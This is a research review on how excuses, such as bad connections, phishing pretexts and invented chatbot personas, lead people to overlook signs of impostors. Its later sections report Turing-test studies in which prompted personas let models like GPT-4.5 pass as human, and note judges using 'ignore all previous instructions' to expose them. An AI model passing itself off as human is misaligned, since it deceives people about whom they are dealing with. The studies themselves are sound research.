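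The results on compression are the closest of these to the accountant's position. An impostor can sit in good light in front of a good camera, so that the face-swapping software works as well as possible, and the connection degrades the video only after the face has been swapped.

### Genuine speakers lose trust when the video glitches

People do not simply make allowances for bad connections. Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson (2025), in *Video call glitches trigger uncanniness and harm consequential life outcomes*, found that glitches harmed honest callers considerably. Their study in *Nature* combined experiments with records of real calls.

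In the experiments, researchers inserted freezes of less than a second into natural pauses in speech, so viewers missed no words. Michigan Public's *Your glitchy video calls may make people mistrust you* (2025) describes one experiment in which people watched a financial adviser's sales pitch and imagined being a potential customer. Those who saw the version with freezes were less interested in working with the adviser. In another experiment, an actor playing a health worker gave advice about sunscreen in a live conversation and produced the glitches during pauses.

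Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) reports that, in a health consultation study of 497 people, 77% were confident about working with the professional after a clean call and 61% after a glitchy one. It also reports that more than 3,000 people who watched recorded job interviews were less likely to recommend hiring a candidate whose video glitched. In 472 real online parole hearings, boards granted parole in 60% of those without glitches and 48% of those with them.

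The parole figures are observational, so they cannot show on their own that glitches caused the difference. Columbia Business School's *Video call glitches can cost you job or your freedom* notes that all the prisoners used the same institutional internet, so who had a bad connection was largely a matter of luck. But the researchers found glitches by searching hearing transcripts for words that indicate one, so they counted only glitches that somebody mentioned. A glitch bad enough to mention may also have kept the board from hearing part of the prisoner's case.

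Less formal conversations show a similar pattern. In a database of 1,645 video conversations, people who experienced glitches liked their partners less and felt less heard. The researchers did not control the glitches here either.

### Uncanniness, disruption and blame

Brucks and colleagues attribute the loss of trust to "uncanniness", a strange or creepy feeling. A video call normally feels like being face to face. When a face freezes or moves choppily, that impression breaks, and the discomfort affects how viewers judge the speaker. Rifkin compares this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at animated characters and robots that look almost human.

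A more ordinary explanation is that glitches are disruptive. Placing the freezes in pauses partly controls for this, because viewers could still follow everything. The researchers also identified ten common types of glitch and had people rate how uncanny each one felt. According to Columbia Business School, the best predictor of a poor evaluation was how unnatural a glitch felt, ahead of how disruptive it looked and whether it affected the sound or the picture. Some freezes of under a second were more unsettling than freezes lasting several seconds, which would be odd if disruption were the main cause. Losing sound did lower evaluations further, because it made the speaker harder to understand.

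The screen-sharing results make it less likely that viewers are blaming the speaker, perhaps for not bothering to find a better connection. Glitches did not harm evaluations when viewers were looking at a shared screen or slides instead of a face, although a careless presenter would be equally to blame in either case. The parole records also weaken this explanation, because prisoners don't choose the prison's internet connection. Neither result tests blame directly, which would require telling some viewers that the speaker caused the glitch and others that the speaker could not have prevented it.

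### A joke about the connection

One of the experiments came close to testing a cover story. After a glitch, the financial adviser joked that some internet connections are said to be better than others and added, "I guess this one's one of the others." Greenfieldboyce (2025), in *Glitchy video calls can quietly tank your success, experiments show*, reports that the joke removed some of the negative feeling, but the adviser still fared worse than in a call with no glitch. Rifkin said a joke was the only potential remedy the team had found so far.

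The remark both blames the connection and tries to be funny, so either could have caused the improvement. Comparing it with a plain apology for the wifi, and with a joke about something else, would separate the two effects. If the excuse caused the improvement, the accountant's unease should fade somewhat when the director mentions the hotel wifi, but if the humour caused it, a plain excuse might have very little effect.

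An innocent explanation may not be enough to remove a glitch's effect. In the parole hearings that counted as glitchy, somebody had mentioned the fault aloud, so the people present generally knew about the problem. Those prisoners still did worse. People may also not realise that a glitch has influenced them. Business people the researchers interviewed about sales calls insisted that brief glitches made no difference. Someone who believes this has no reason to correct for the effect, whatever excuse the speaker gives.

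### Liking a caller less and doubting who they are

The people in these studies decided whether to hire someone, follow their advice or let them out of prison, which is different from deciding whether they were an impostor. A parole board that turned a prisoner down after a glitchy hearing presumably didn't doubt the prisoner's identity. Because the studies included no fakes and no question about identity, they can't show whether glitches change sensitivity or the criterion. An accountant who finds the director's frozen face unpleasant might ring back to check, but might equally approve the payment to get the call over with.

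An impostor on a bad line presumably loses as much trust as an honest caller would. That loss is not very large, since most people still had confidence in the health worker after the glitchy consultation. An impostor who needs only one payment approved can accept a somewhat lower chance of success on each call if the poor picture also hides the edge of the swapped face.

Whether a poor signal makes people suspicious seems to depend on whether they have been told to look for fakes. Viewers who knew they were looking for deepfakes judged 40% of genuine clips to be fake when the video was heavily compressed, up from 28%. Players in the voice-message game had no such warning, and none of them questioned the fake while playing, although 13 later mentioned its poor sound. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

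Putting the accountant on guard might not help either. After a few weeks of challenging every caller with a bad picture, and mostly offending colleagues with bad wifi, the accountant might well be more willing to believe the next caller who apologised for the connection.

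## Does a good reason make people dismiss warning signs they notice?

Workplace email shows more clearly than video how people respond to a fault once they have a reason to trust the message. A phishing email poses as a message from a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or open a file. Its faults, such as a misspelt address, stay on the screen as long as the email is open, so masking cannot explain why a reader accepts the email despite them. Many employers also send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and count how many people click.

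### One address, two readings

*User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) describes 4.5 years of these exercises in one NIST unit of about 70 people. Over the first 12 exercises the click rate ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, and nobody could explain why, so after each of the last three, in 2016, the researchers asked staff why they had or had not clicked. In those three, 8 of 69 people (11.6%) clicked on a fake notice about a new voicemail, 15 of 73 (20.5%) on a fake unpaid invoice and 6 of 66 (9.1%) on a fake order confirmation.

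The invoice appeared to come from Jill Preston, a fictitious NIST employee, at a genuine-looking nist.gov address. The text mentioned a Word document, but the attachment was a zip file. People who opened it found the address reassuring. One wrote that "it came from a Fed", and another assumed that Preston worked in finance. Some people who didn't open it found the same address suspicious, because a NIST colleague wouldn't normally send an invoice that way. Several of them looked for Preston in the staff directory and didn't find her.

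Staff who handled payments tended to find the invoice email believable, and a real unpaid invoice had recently caused trouble in the unit. Staff who never dealt with invoices wondered why they had received one, and then looked for faults in the email. Security researchers use the term "premise alignment" for how well a message's story fits the recipient's work and expectations.

Not everyone fell for a message that fit their work. One person who managed projects noticed that the invoice number didn't match the series used for either project, and that invoices never came as zip files. The accountant is in a similar position, because a payment request is believable in that job, but the accountant also knows from the job what a normal one looks like.

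### What people did with the faults

People can click on a message that suits their job without explaining away any warning signs. They may never look for faults, or they may notice one but give more weight to something reassuring. They may also have doubts but be more afraid of ignoring a genuine invoice.

Greene and colleagues mostly favour the first explanation, that a believable story gave people no reason to think harder. But some people who clicked had noticed something, including one who recalled that the invoice "Seemed a little out of the ordinary but legit email address". This person was weighing one clue against another, because a legitimate address makes an attack less likely but doesn't explain why the email looks odd.

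Two other answers come closer to explaining away a warning sign. One employee who clicked had spoken the day before to someone new in accounts payable and thought the invoice came from that person, which would account for the unfamiliar name. Another connected the strange voicemail notice with recent talk of changing the phone system. The staff came up with these explanations themselves, as the emails offered neither.

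The two groups also feared different consequences. Clickers worried about missing a payment or failing to respond, while the others worried about viruses. Fear of ignoring a real invoice would raise the criterion (c), even if the email looked just as suspicious.

In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) observed people as a phishing email arrived instead of relying on their recollections. Fourteen employees of a European university agreed to let a researcher observe them at work, without knowing that the study was about phishing. Each received an email that appeared to come from the professor who led their group and asked them to check that they could log in to a website.

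Four people clicked. Three described an automatic reaction, and one of those three had been expecting news of a department website. The fourth noticed that something did not make sense, because they did not know which website the professor meant. They then came up with an innocent explanation, that it might be a site where staff had to create a profile, and clicked. This is a single case, but it shows how someone can be suspicious and still click.

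Most of the people who did not click looked at the sender's address only after something else had bothered them, often that the request made no sense. A request that makes sense may therefore keep people from noticing an email's other faults, because it removes the oddity that would have prompted them to look.

Feelings may also affect whether people dismiss warning signs. Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler (2026), in *I didn’t know I would be this excited not to be scammed*, tested 41 people in a scenario that included a simulated phishing attack. Negative emotions led participants to stop and detect the phishing email, while those who were fooled treated the email as a problem to solve. The NIST staff who worried about an unpaid invoice seem to have treated their email the same way.

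The NIST surveys have several weaknesses as evidence. They cover one unit at a security-conscious institute, and a single researcher coded the answers. Only 22 clickers replied across the three exercises. They answered soon after learning that they had failed, when "it fitted my work" was a more comfortable answer than "I wasn't paying attention". The researchers waited a week before surveying the 58 non-clickers who replied. People were not randomly assigned to handle invoices, so those who did may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how many attachments they open in a day.

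Phishing exercises generally test staff only on fake emails, so they don't measure how often staff mistake real emails for fakes. Without that false-alarm rate, they can't show whether a plausible story makes staff worse at telling fake emails from real ones (lower sensitivity) or less willing to call any email fake (a higher criterion).

### Putting a number on the story

If click rates depend on the story in a phishing test email, an employer cannot tell from a falling rate whether its staff have improved or the emails have become easier to spot. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) proposes a way to rate each email's difficulty in advance. The rater counts the email's cues, which include spelling mistakes, odd attachments, missing logos and urgent language, then rates its premise alignment (how well its story fits the recipients' work) as high, medium or low. A grid combines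 the two into a difficulty rating.

| Cues in the email | High alignment | Medium alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

The grid gives the story more weight than the cues. An email with as many as 14 cues still counts as very difficult if its story fits the recipients well.

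In three of the seven phishing exercises that Steves and colleagues rated, the emails had almost the same number of cues, or warning signs, but recipients clicked far more often on the one whose premise aligned most closely with their work. A warning about a compromised security token had 12 cues and medium alignment, and 8.7% of recipients clicked. A Valentine's card had 13 cues and low alignment, and 11.0% clicked. A notice that the recipient had visited forbidden websites had 14 cues and high alignment, and 43.8% clicked.

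The gap is striking, but the website notice also threatened disciplinary action, and it went to a single unit, while the token and Valentine emails went to about 5,000 staff each. Of those two, the email with the poorer fit drew slightly more clicks, the opposite of what we would expect if a better fit led to more clicks.

The scale's success on these seven emails is not an independent test either, because Steves and colleagues used these emails' click rates to set the cutoff between "few" and "some" cues, and rated the premises themselves after the exercises.

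The count also mixes faults with persuasive details. Posing as a colleague and imitating a business process both count as cues, so adding them can get an email rated as easier to detect, even though they make the email's story more plausible. Steves and colleagues accept that the same cue can make one reader suspicious and persuade another, and they planned to refine the count.

### Testing the scale on thousands of people

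*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a much larger test at a US financial technology firm. Each of 12,511 employees received one of 19 fake emails, chosen at random. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

This supports the scale as a whole, but it cannot show how much of the increase came from the story. The hard emails had both fewer cues and higher alignment than the easy ones, so the same figures would appear if only the cues mattered. Separating the two effects would have required emails with many cues and an excellent story, and others with no cues and a poor story.

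The firm had also randomly assigned staff to training. Some watched lectures and took a quiz, others also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until afterwards. Trained staff clicked on 10.5% of the emails and untrained staff on 9.8%, a difference well within chance. If people clicked mainly because they did not know the warning signs, training should have helped. The result is consistent with people knowing the signs but not looking for them, or dismissing them when the message makes sense. It is also consistent with more ordinary explanations, such as staff forgetting the course.

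Training may have helped more with the hard emails. Relative to its effect on easy emails, it lowered clicks on hard ones by about 9 or 10 percentage points. But the untrained group had only 462 people, and Rozema and Davis did not consider the overall interaction between training and difficulty significant.

A second large study seems to contradict the scale. In *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 68,000 fake emails from 96 campaigns at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. They concluded that the scale's difficulty rating was not an important predictor of dangerous behaviour. However, they report click rates in two ways, and the results differ considerably depending on which is used.

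| Difficulty | All emails counted together | Average across campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 8% | 6.5% |
| Moderately to least | 9% | 6.9% |
| Moderately | 7% | 11.8% |
| Very | 11% | 14.8% |

When every email counts equally, the moderately difficult ones have the lowest click rate. But 58% of those emails came from six campaigns at one organisation, where clicks fell considerably after the first few campaigns. Almost half the moderately difficult emails were also from campaigns that linked to a page asking for login details, and people generally clicked less in those campaigns. When every campaign counts equally, the click rate rises with each step up in difficulty, much as it did at the financial firm. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, although averaging by campaign has the drawback of giving a tiny campaign as much influence as a huge one.

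Braun and colleagues found that other features mattered more. Emails tailored to the organisation drew clicks from 10% of recipients, compared with 7% for generic ones. Tailoring comes closest in their data to a better-fitting story, though the tailored emails often looked more authentic too. Stories warning of a compromised account fooled only 3% of recipients, while those about limited offers and special events fooled 12%. Braun and colleagues suggest that frightening emails make people careful. This fits Weidhaas and colleagues' findings on negative emotions, but not the result at NIST, where a threatening website notice fooled nearly half its recipients.

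### Does it matter which fault people see?

NIST researchers also studied the faults that can give a phishing email away. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 of these cues, of five types, on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey, completed by nearly 3,000 people, suggest that clicking did not differ between types of cue.

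Jacobs and colleagues compared types of cue with each other, so their finding doesn't show that faults hardly matter or that the story determines whether readers are fooled. The result could look the same whether spelling mistakes and strange links both put off many readers to about the same extent or hardly anyone noticed either. The finding gives some support to the Phish Scale's practice of counting all cues alike, but a test of the story's effect would need to hold the cues steady and change how well the email fitted the recipient's work.

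Bohil (2026), in *Surface vs semantic feature priority in phishing email judgments*, compared cues with story more directly and found that the cues mattered more. Fifty-eight people rated 50 emails on five features. Two were surface features (an abnormal structure and links urging the reader to act), and three concerned meaning (how plausible the premise was, how personal the message was, and whether it promised too much). Bohil then built statistical models to predict how authentic and how dangerous each person thought each email was. The simplest model that predicted these judgments well used only the two surface features. It correctly predicted whether a person rated an email's authenticity as low, medium or high 65% of the time.

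Bohil's result is the best evidence here against the idea that people judge the story first, but the setting may explain part of the difference from NIST. Bohil's participants all rated the same set of emails, so an invoice could match a payment they were expecting only by luck. They also had to rate every feature of every email, including its faults, so a plausible story would have had little chance to stop them from looking for faults. Distler's university staff, by contrast, mostly checked the address only after something had made them suspicious.

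### Would any reason do?

A well-known experiment seems to show that a reason need not make sense to persuade people. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

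| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. Langer and colleagues argued that people were following a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, without considering what the reason was. When the favour was large, giving the empty reason was no more effective than giving none, which they took as a sign that people start thinking when agreeing would inconvenience them.

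Popular accounts often mention only the small favours, and even for those the evidence is thin. Of the 15 people given the empty reason, 14 agreed, compared with 9 of the 15 given no reason, a difference of five people. That is 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 14 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 60 points.

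With small and large favours combined, 15 of 40 people agreed when they heard no reason, 20 of 40 when they heard the empty one and 25 of 40 when they heard the real one. The empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so the increase could easily be chance. The contrast between small and large favours is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of about 19. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis and could have unintentionally asked more warmly in some conditions.

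*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, did not reproduce the result. It reports four studies, three of them at photocopiers. In the first, with 82 people, "because I feel really sick" won more agreement than "because I don't want to wait". The next two, with 42 and 96 people, compared the original requests with requests that gave reasons within the speaker's control, and the latter won less agreement. If people responded only to the form of a reason, all of these reasons should have worked about equally well. The studies changed the wording, so they are not an exact repeat, but they suggest that people paid attention to what the reason was.

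This makes cover stories more worrying than the original finding did, because an impostor can find a good excuse as easily as an empty one. Sickness worked well as an excuse, apparently because nobody chooses to be sick, and callers can likewise present bad wifi or tiredness as something they could not help.

In both sets of photocopier studies, though, the reason supported a request, as a pretext does. The studies didn't test authentication, since nobody wondered whether the person in the queue was an impostor, and there was no fault to explain. Even taken at face value, the 1978 results suggest that an empty reason would do little to help an impostor get a $1 million payment from the accountant, because that is a very large favour.

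### Excuses for people we know

An excuse may matter more when it seems to come from someone familiar. Canham claims that people more readily justify odd behaviour in someone they know. This claim is based on personal interviews with victims of gift card scams, in which a scammer poses as a boss and asks an employee to buy gift cards.

Victims can describe the excuses they made for the supposed boss, which is useful evidence that people make such excuses. The claim is plausible, but interviews with victims alone can't establish it. Employees who saw through the scam may have considered the same excuses and rejected them, and victims might have excused a stranger just as readily.

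Canham also claims that people "explain away" inconsistencies when a pretext fits their job, citing the 2018 NIST study. In that study, staff were more likely to click when an email's story fit their work, and a few respondents found innocent reasons for something odd. But "explain away" is Canham's phrase, and the NIST researchers put more emphasis on people not looking closely. Steves and colleagues later described staff who "completely ignore or largely discount suspicious cues", which could mean either overlooking the cues or explaining them away. None of the three emails in the surveys came from anyone the staff knew, so the study does not support the claim about familiar people.

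Other exercises give mixed evidence on familiarity. The most successful of the seven NIST emails, which 49.3% of recipients clicked, appeared to come from the institute's director, using a personal Gmail account. It also announced a new safety requirement to a unit responsible for safety and had only seven cues that it was fake, so the director's name was one of several advantages.

At the university, every email carried the name of the participant's own professor, and ten of the fourteen participants did not click. Knowing the professor helped some of them notice that the email was in the wrong language or used a full name where the professor would have used a nickname.

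Canham also expects people to be better at spotting inconsistent behaviour in someone they know very well. This is compatible with the claim that they are more forgiving of that person. Years of working with the director might raise both the accountant's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), and whether familiarity helped overall would depend on which change was larger.

### The missing experiment

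No published experiment appears to have given a random half of its participants an excuse for a poor signal or odd behaviour and compared how well the two halves told fake speakers from genuine ones. Researchers have tested parts of the question separately.

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, visual distortion made a genuine speaker's message much less credible, even though the content was the same. The researchers then varied the clarity of the speech, the match between sound and picture, and whether the face or voice was synthetic, but they did not vary whether anyone explained the fault.

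*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) states that no earlier study of how people detect voice deepfakes had varied the type of fake, the trust setting and the way listeners respond all at once. Its hypotheses concern whether trust changes people's accuracy and their ratings of quality, not the effect of an excuse.

The video-call experiment with the financial adviser's joke did vary something like an excuse, but it included no fakes.

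*Hello, It's Me* (2021) comes closest to testing this directly, in a set of 14 interviews. Each participant spoke to two interviewers, one real and one with a fairly low-quality synthetic voice. In ten of the interviews, the real interviewer said beforehand that the other was feeling unwell and would only join in now and then. The researchers left this excuse out of the other four to see what difference it made.

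None of the 14 showed any suspicion or hesitation during the interview. Seven later said that the illness had settled any concerns about the voice. Others thought of innocent causes themselves. Two said the speaker seemed to have a cold, and one suspected a poor microphone.

The seven who mentioned the illness are the closest example in this research of people explaining away a bad signal. The excuse could only settle a concern they already had, so they must have heard the fault. But they said this after learning of the deception, when the excuse was also a convenient defence for having missed it.

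The comparison between the two groups shows almost nothing, because nobody in either group was suspicious. Even if half of all people would doubt such a voice when they heard no excuse, there would be about a one in sixteen chance that none of four people would. Participants also had other reasons to trust the voice. Some mentioned the obviously human interviewer beside it and the fact that the invitation came from their own department. Because the unfamiliar voice was always synthetic, the interviews cannot show whether the excuse would have made people fairer to a genuine speaker with a cold.

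A proper test would need genuine and fake callers, clear and poor connections, and an excuse that only some participants hear, but it need not be very large. Suppose the excuse had the same effect as in the invented example at the start, cutting the share of fakes that people flag from 80% to 63%. Researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting that drop with about 110 people per group, each judging one fake caller on a poor connection. To detect the matching fall in false alarms, from 20% to 9%, they would need roughly 160 more people per group, each judging one genuine caller. The total for the poor connection would be about 540 people, fewer than took part in the deepfake experiments on compressed video.

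## How did invented characters help chatbots pass as human?

Chatbot designers have been giving their programs innocent reasons for odd replies since the 1960s. The best-known test of whether a program can pass as human is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then picks out which one is the person. A program that misunderstands half the judge's questions is easy to identify, unless it plays a character who might misunderstand them too.

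### The therapist and the patient

ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, searched each message for a keyword and rearranged the words around it. "You are very helpful" might get the reply "What makes you think I am very helpful". If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock remark. In an example from *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), a user complains about being around people and ELIZA replies "Please go on."

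The best-known version of Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum said he needed a setting where ignorance would not spoil the illusion. If a psychiatrist asks to hear about San Francisco's fishing fleet, the patient assumes the psychiatrist wants to get them talking, and doesn't wonder how such a clever person can know nothing about it. ELIZA never had to excuse its ignorance, because users came up with the excuse themselves.

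Weizenbaum thought a puzzling reply might even improve a user's opinion of the program, but he expected that a user who had to keep inventing reasons for such replies would eventually stop believing in it.

PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, simulated a patient with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program searched each message for signs of ill will and adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. These numbers helped determine which prewritten reply it gave. When it recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or started a new one.

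Replies like PARRY's would seem evasive from most people, but a psychiatrist might well expect them from a patient with paranoia. When an interviewer asked why people stared, PARRY answered "What about my looks?" When the interviewer asked how it liked the hospital, it answered "I don't communicate very much with others." It could also talk about the Mafia, whatever the question had been.

To test PARRY, eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two patients was a program, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) chose correctly. In case the psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf sent the same transcripts to 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right. Popular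 accounts often give 48% as the psychiatrists' score.

Paranoia could explain the odd replies in both transcripts equally well. If real patients often answer strangely, a strange answer is poor evidence of a program, just as a glitch on a bad connection is poor evidence of an impostor. The test's design also helped PARRY, because the interviewers had no reason to set traps for a machine and the judges could not ask their own questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who only read Turing-test transcripts were less accurate than judges who had held the conversations, and did worse than chance overall.

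Colby and Hilf accepted that PARRY would fail a stricter test in which the judges did the interviewing. With only 41 replies, the psychiatrists' true success rate could plausibly have been from about 36% to 67%.

### The boy from Ukraine

The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. People could attribute its clumsy English to writing in a second language and its ignorance to its age. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, said a boy of 13 could claim to know anything, but nobody would be surprised if he didn't know everything.

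Goostman convinced 29% of the judges that it was human at a contest in 2012, and 33% (10 of 30) at another in London in 2014. The University of Reading, which organised the 2014 contest, announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The organisers based their pass mark on Turing's prediction that, by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling human from machine after five minutes. They also stressed that judges could ask about anything, whereas some earlier contests had restricted the topic.

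Critics objected that the character had made the test easier. A judge expects little general knowledge from a 13-year-old and little fluency from someone writing in a foreign language, so wrong or evasive answers hardly hurt the program. The pass mark was also doubtful. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that Turing's 70% figure came from a separate prediction, not from the test's criterion. If Goostman had convinced one fewer judge in 2014, it would have scored exactly 30%.

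The critics were right that fooling someone who expects very little is less of an achievement, although the organisers could fairly reply that Turing never said what sort of person a machine should imitate, so a 13-year-old Ukrainian was a legitimate choice. Neither side could show how much the character had helped, because nobody appears to have entered the same program without it.

### GPT-4.5 with and without a persona

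Large language models made that comparison easy because researchers can change a model's character by changing its instructions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. In each game, a judge messaged a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which was human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They took turns as judges and as the AI's human rivals.

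In some games, Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to convince the judge that it was human and gave it practical information, such as the rules and recent news. In others, they added a persona. They tested Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in the same two ways and used GPT-4o and ELIZA without personas for comparison. The table shows how often judges chose the AI as the human.

| AI system | Prolific participants | Undergraduates | Both groups |
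|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% of 147 games | 69.2% of 107 games | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% of 76 | 27.7% of 65 | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 64.7% of 139 | 45.4% of 108 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47.1% of 70 | 26.4% of 53 | 38% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% of 71 | 16.7% of 54 | 21% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% of 73 | 18.3% of 60 | 23% |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by about 33 percentage points with Prolific participants and 42 with undergraduates. LLaMa-3.1 gained about half as much, 18 and 19 points. The undergraduates were harder to fool in every case, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life and the latest slang. They still usually picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a real student.

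Each judge had to choose which of the two was the machine, so a general reluctance to call anyone a machine would not have helped the AI. GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than the person it was compared with, and it did so 73% of the time. This is far above the 50% expected by chance, which means that judges could tell the two apart but tended to mistake the AI for the human.

Nearly a quarter of ELIZA's judges chose the 1960s program over a real person, even though they had no reason to think they were talking to a therapist. Some did so because they didn't expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude. Goostman's scores of 29% and 33% are not much higher, although the contests differed in too many ways for a close comparison.

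The published version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a third experiment with 15-minute games. Over 396 games, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, both with the same persona, and chose ELIZA 17% of the time. The longer games therefore did not expose either model, but neither played without the persona, so the experiment cannot show how much the persona still helped after 15 minutes.

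The accountant's position is closer to that of the judge in a two-party test, who talks to a single partner and has nobody to compare them with. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes one such test, in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. *Who are you?* describes a much larger online game, in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a model playing a character. Players who were chatting with a model recognised it only 60% of the time.

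### What the judges noticed

Jones and Bergen chose their persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts. They told the model to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture, knew little about the wider world and didn't try very hard to seem human. They also told it to use slang such as "fr" and "ngl", leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and mostly reply in fewer than five words. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, count 187 words in these instructions, compared with 21 in the basic request to seem human.

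Judges most often explained their choices by the witness's writing style (27%), such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. The flow of the conversation was the next most common reason (23%), including whether a witness dodged questions. Many judges said they just had a feeling. These explanations may not show what actually swayed them, as *Identity from the Outside* points out about an earlier test.

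Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings or humour in half. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". They were least often right when they asked about the weather or human experiences, possibly because models are trained on so much text about both.

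Few judges tried strange messages, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Still, such messages are appealing as a test because the persona prepared the model to chat as a shy teenager, not to answer random letters.

### Was it the excuse or the style?

The persona could have helped in two ways. It made the messages shorter, slangier and less like the tidy paragraphs people expect from AI. It also gave judges a reason to forgive curt or ignorant answers, because they would expect no better from a shy 19-year-old. Only the second involves a cover story. Jones and Bergen put the style and the backstory in the same prompt, so their comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

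The persona probably changed the timing as well. To imitate typing, the experimenters delayed each AI message by about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 20-character reply would take roughly 6 seconds and a 150-character reply 45 seconds. A model that wrote short messages would have seemed quicker and could have sent more of them in a five-minute game.

Style seems the better explanation for much of the effect. Jones and Bergen gave the backstory only to the model, so the judges would learn the character's age only if it came up in conversation or they guessed it from the slang. With so much small talk, it may well have come up, but nobody appears to have measured how often it did or whether it changed the verdict.

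Witnesses also hardly needed an excuse for ignorance. Judges now expect an AI to know nearly everything, so a witness who doesn't know an answer seems more human even without an excuse. Judges who chose a witness because they "didn't know something that any AI should know" were among those most often right. Early programs such as ELIZA and PARRY knew very little, so ignorance could expose them, and a character had to explain it.

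A newer test in Finland also suggests that style matters. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human, then used them in 36 games in Finnish. The instructions described a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who typed quickly on a phone. They allowed the model to forget details, avoid questions, contradict itself a little and be unsure, which excused most of the faults that might expose a chatbot.

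The judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. They seldom looked for the faults the instructions had allowed for. Only 9 of their 178 interim judgments relied mainly on consistency or other clues from earlier in the conversation. Style misled them far more, as in the 23 judgments where they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Of these, 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided.

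The Finnish test had no version without a character, so it cannot show how much the character helped. The model also received the length of the human's answer and matched it, which removed another possible clue. The 36 games are too few to rule out that Finnish judges have some ability to spot the model.

Stylistic tricks may explain more of GPT-4.5's success than Jones and Bergen suggest. They argue that such tricks cannot be the full explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person. But if judges rely heavily on style, a model that writes the way they imagine people write could beat a real person who punctuates carefully. The Finnish judges made a similar mistake when they chose the more colloquial answer.

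An invented character can also give a chatbot new ways to fail. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. An invented climber invites questions from other climbers, while an introverted teenager who claims to know very little gives a judge less to ask about.

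### How to separate them

Researchers could test whether the excuse matters by showing new judges the same conversations with and without the backstory. The transcripts from the San Diego study are public, and two projects have reused 557 pairs of them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems judge them, and *HAL* (2026) uses AI judges to collect the cues that distinguish the people from the models.

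The researchers would first remove any mention of the writer's age or personality from the conversations. Half the judges would read that the writer was a shy 19-year-old, and the other half would get no description. Each judge would see one conversation at a time and decide whether the writer was human. The description would have to appear with real people's conversations as well as the models', or judges might learn to treat it as a sign of a machine.

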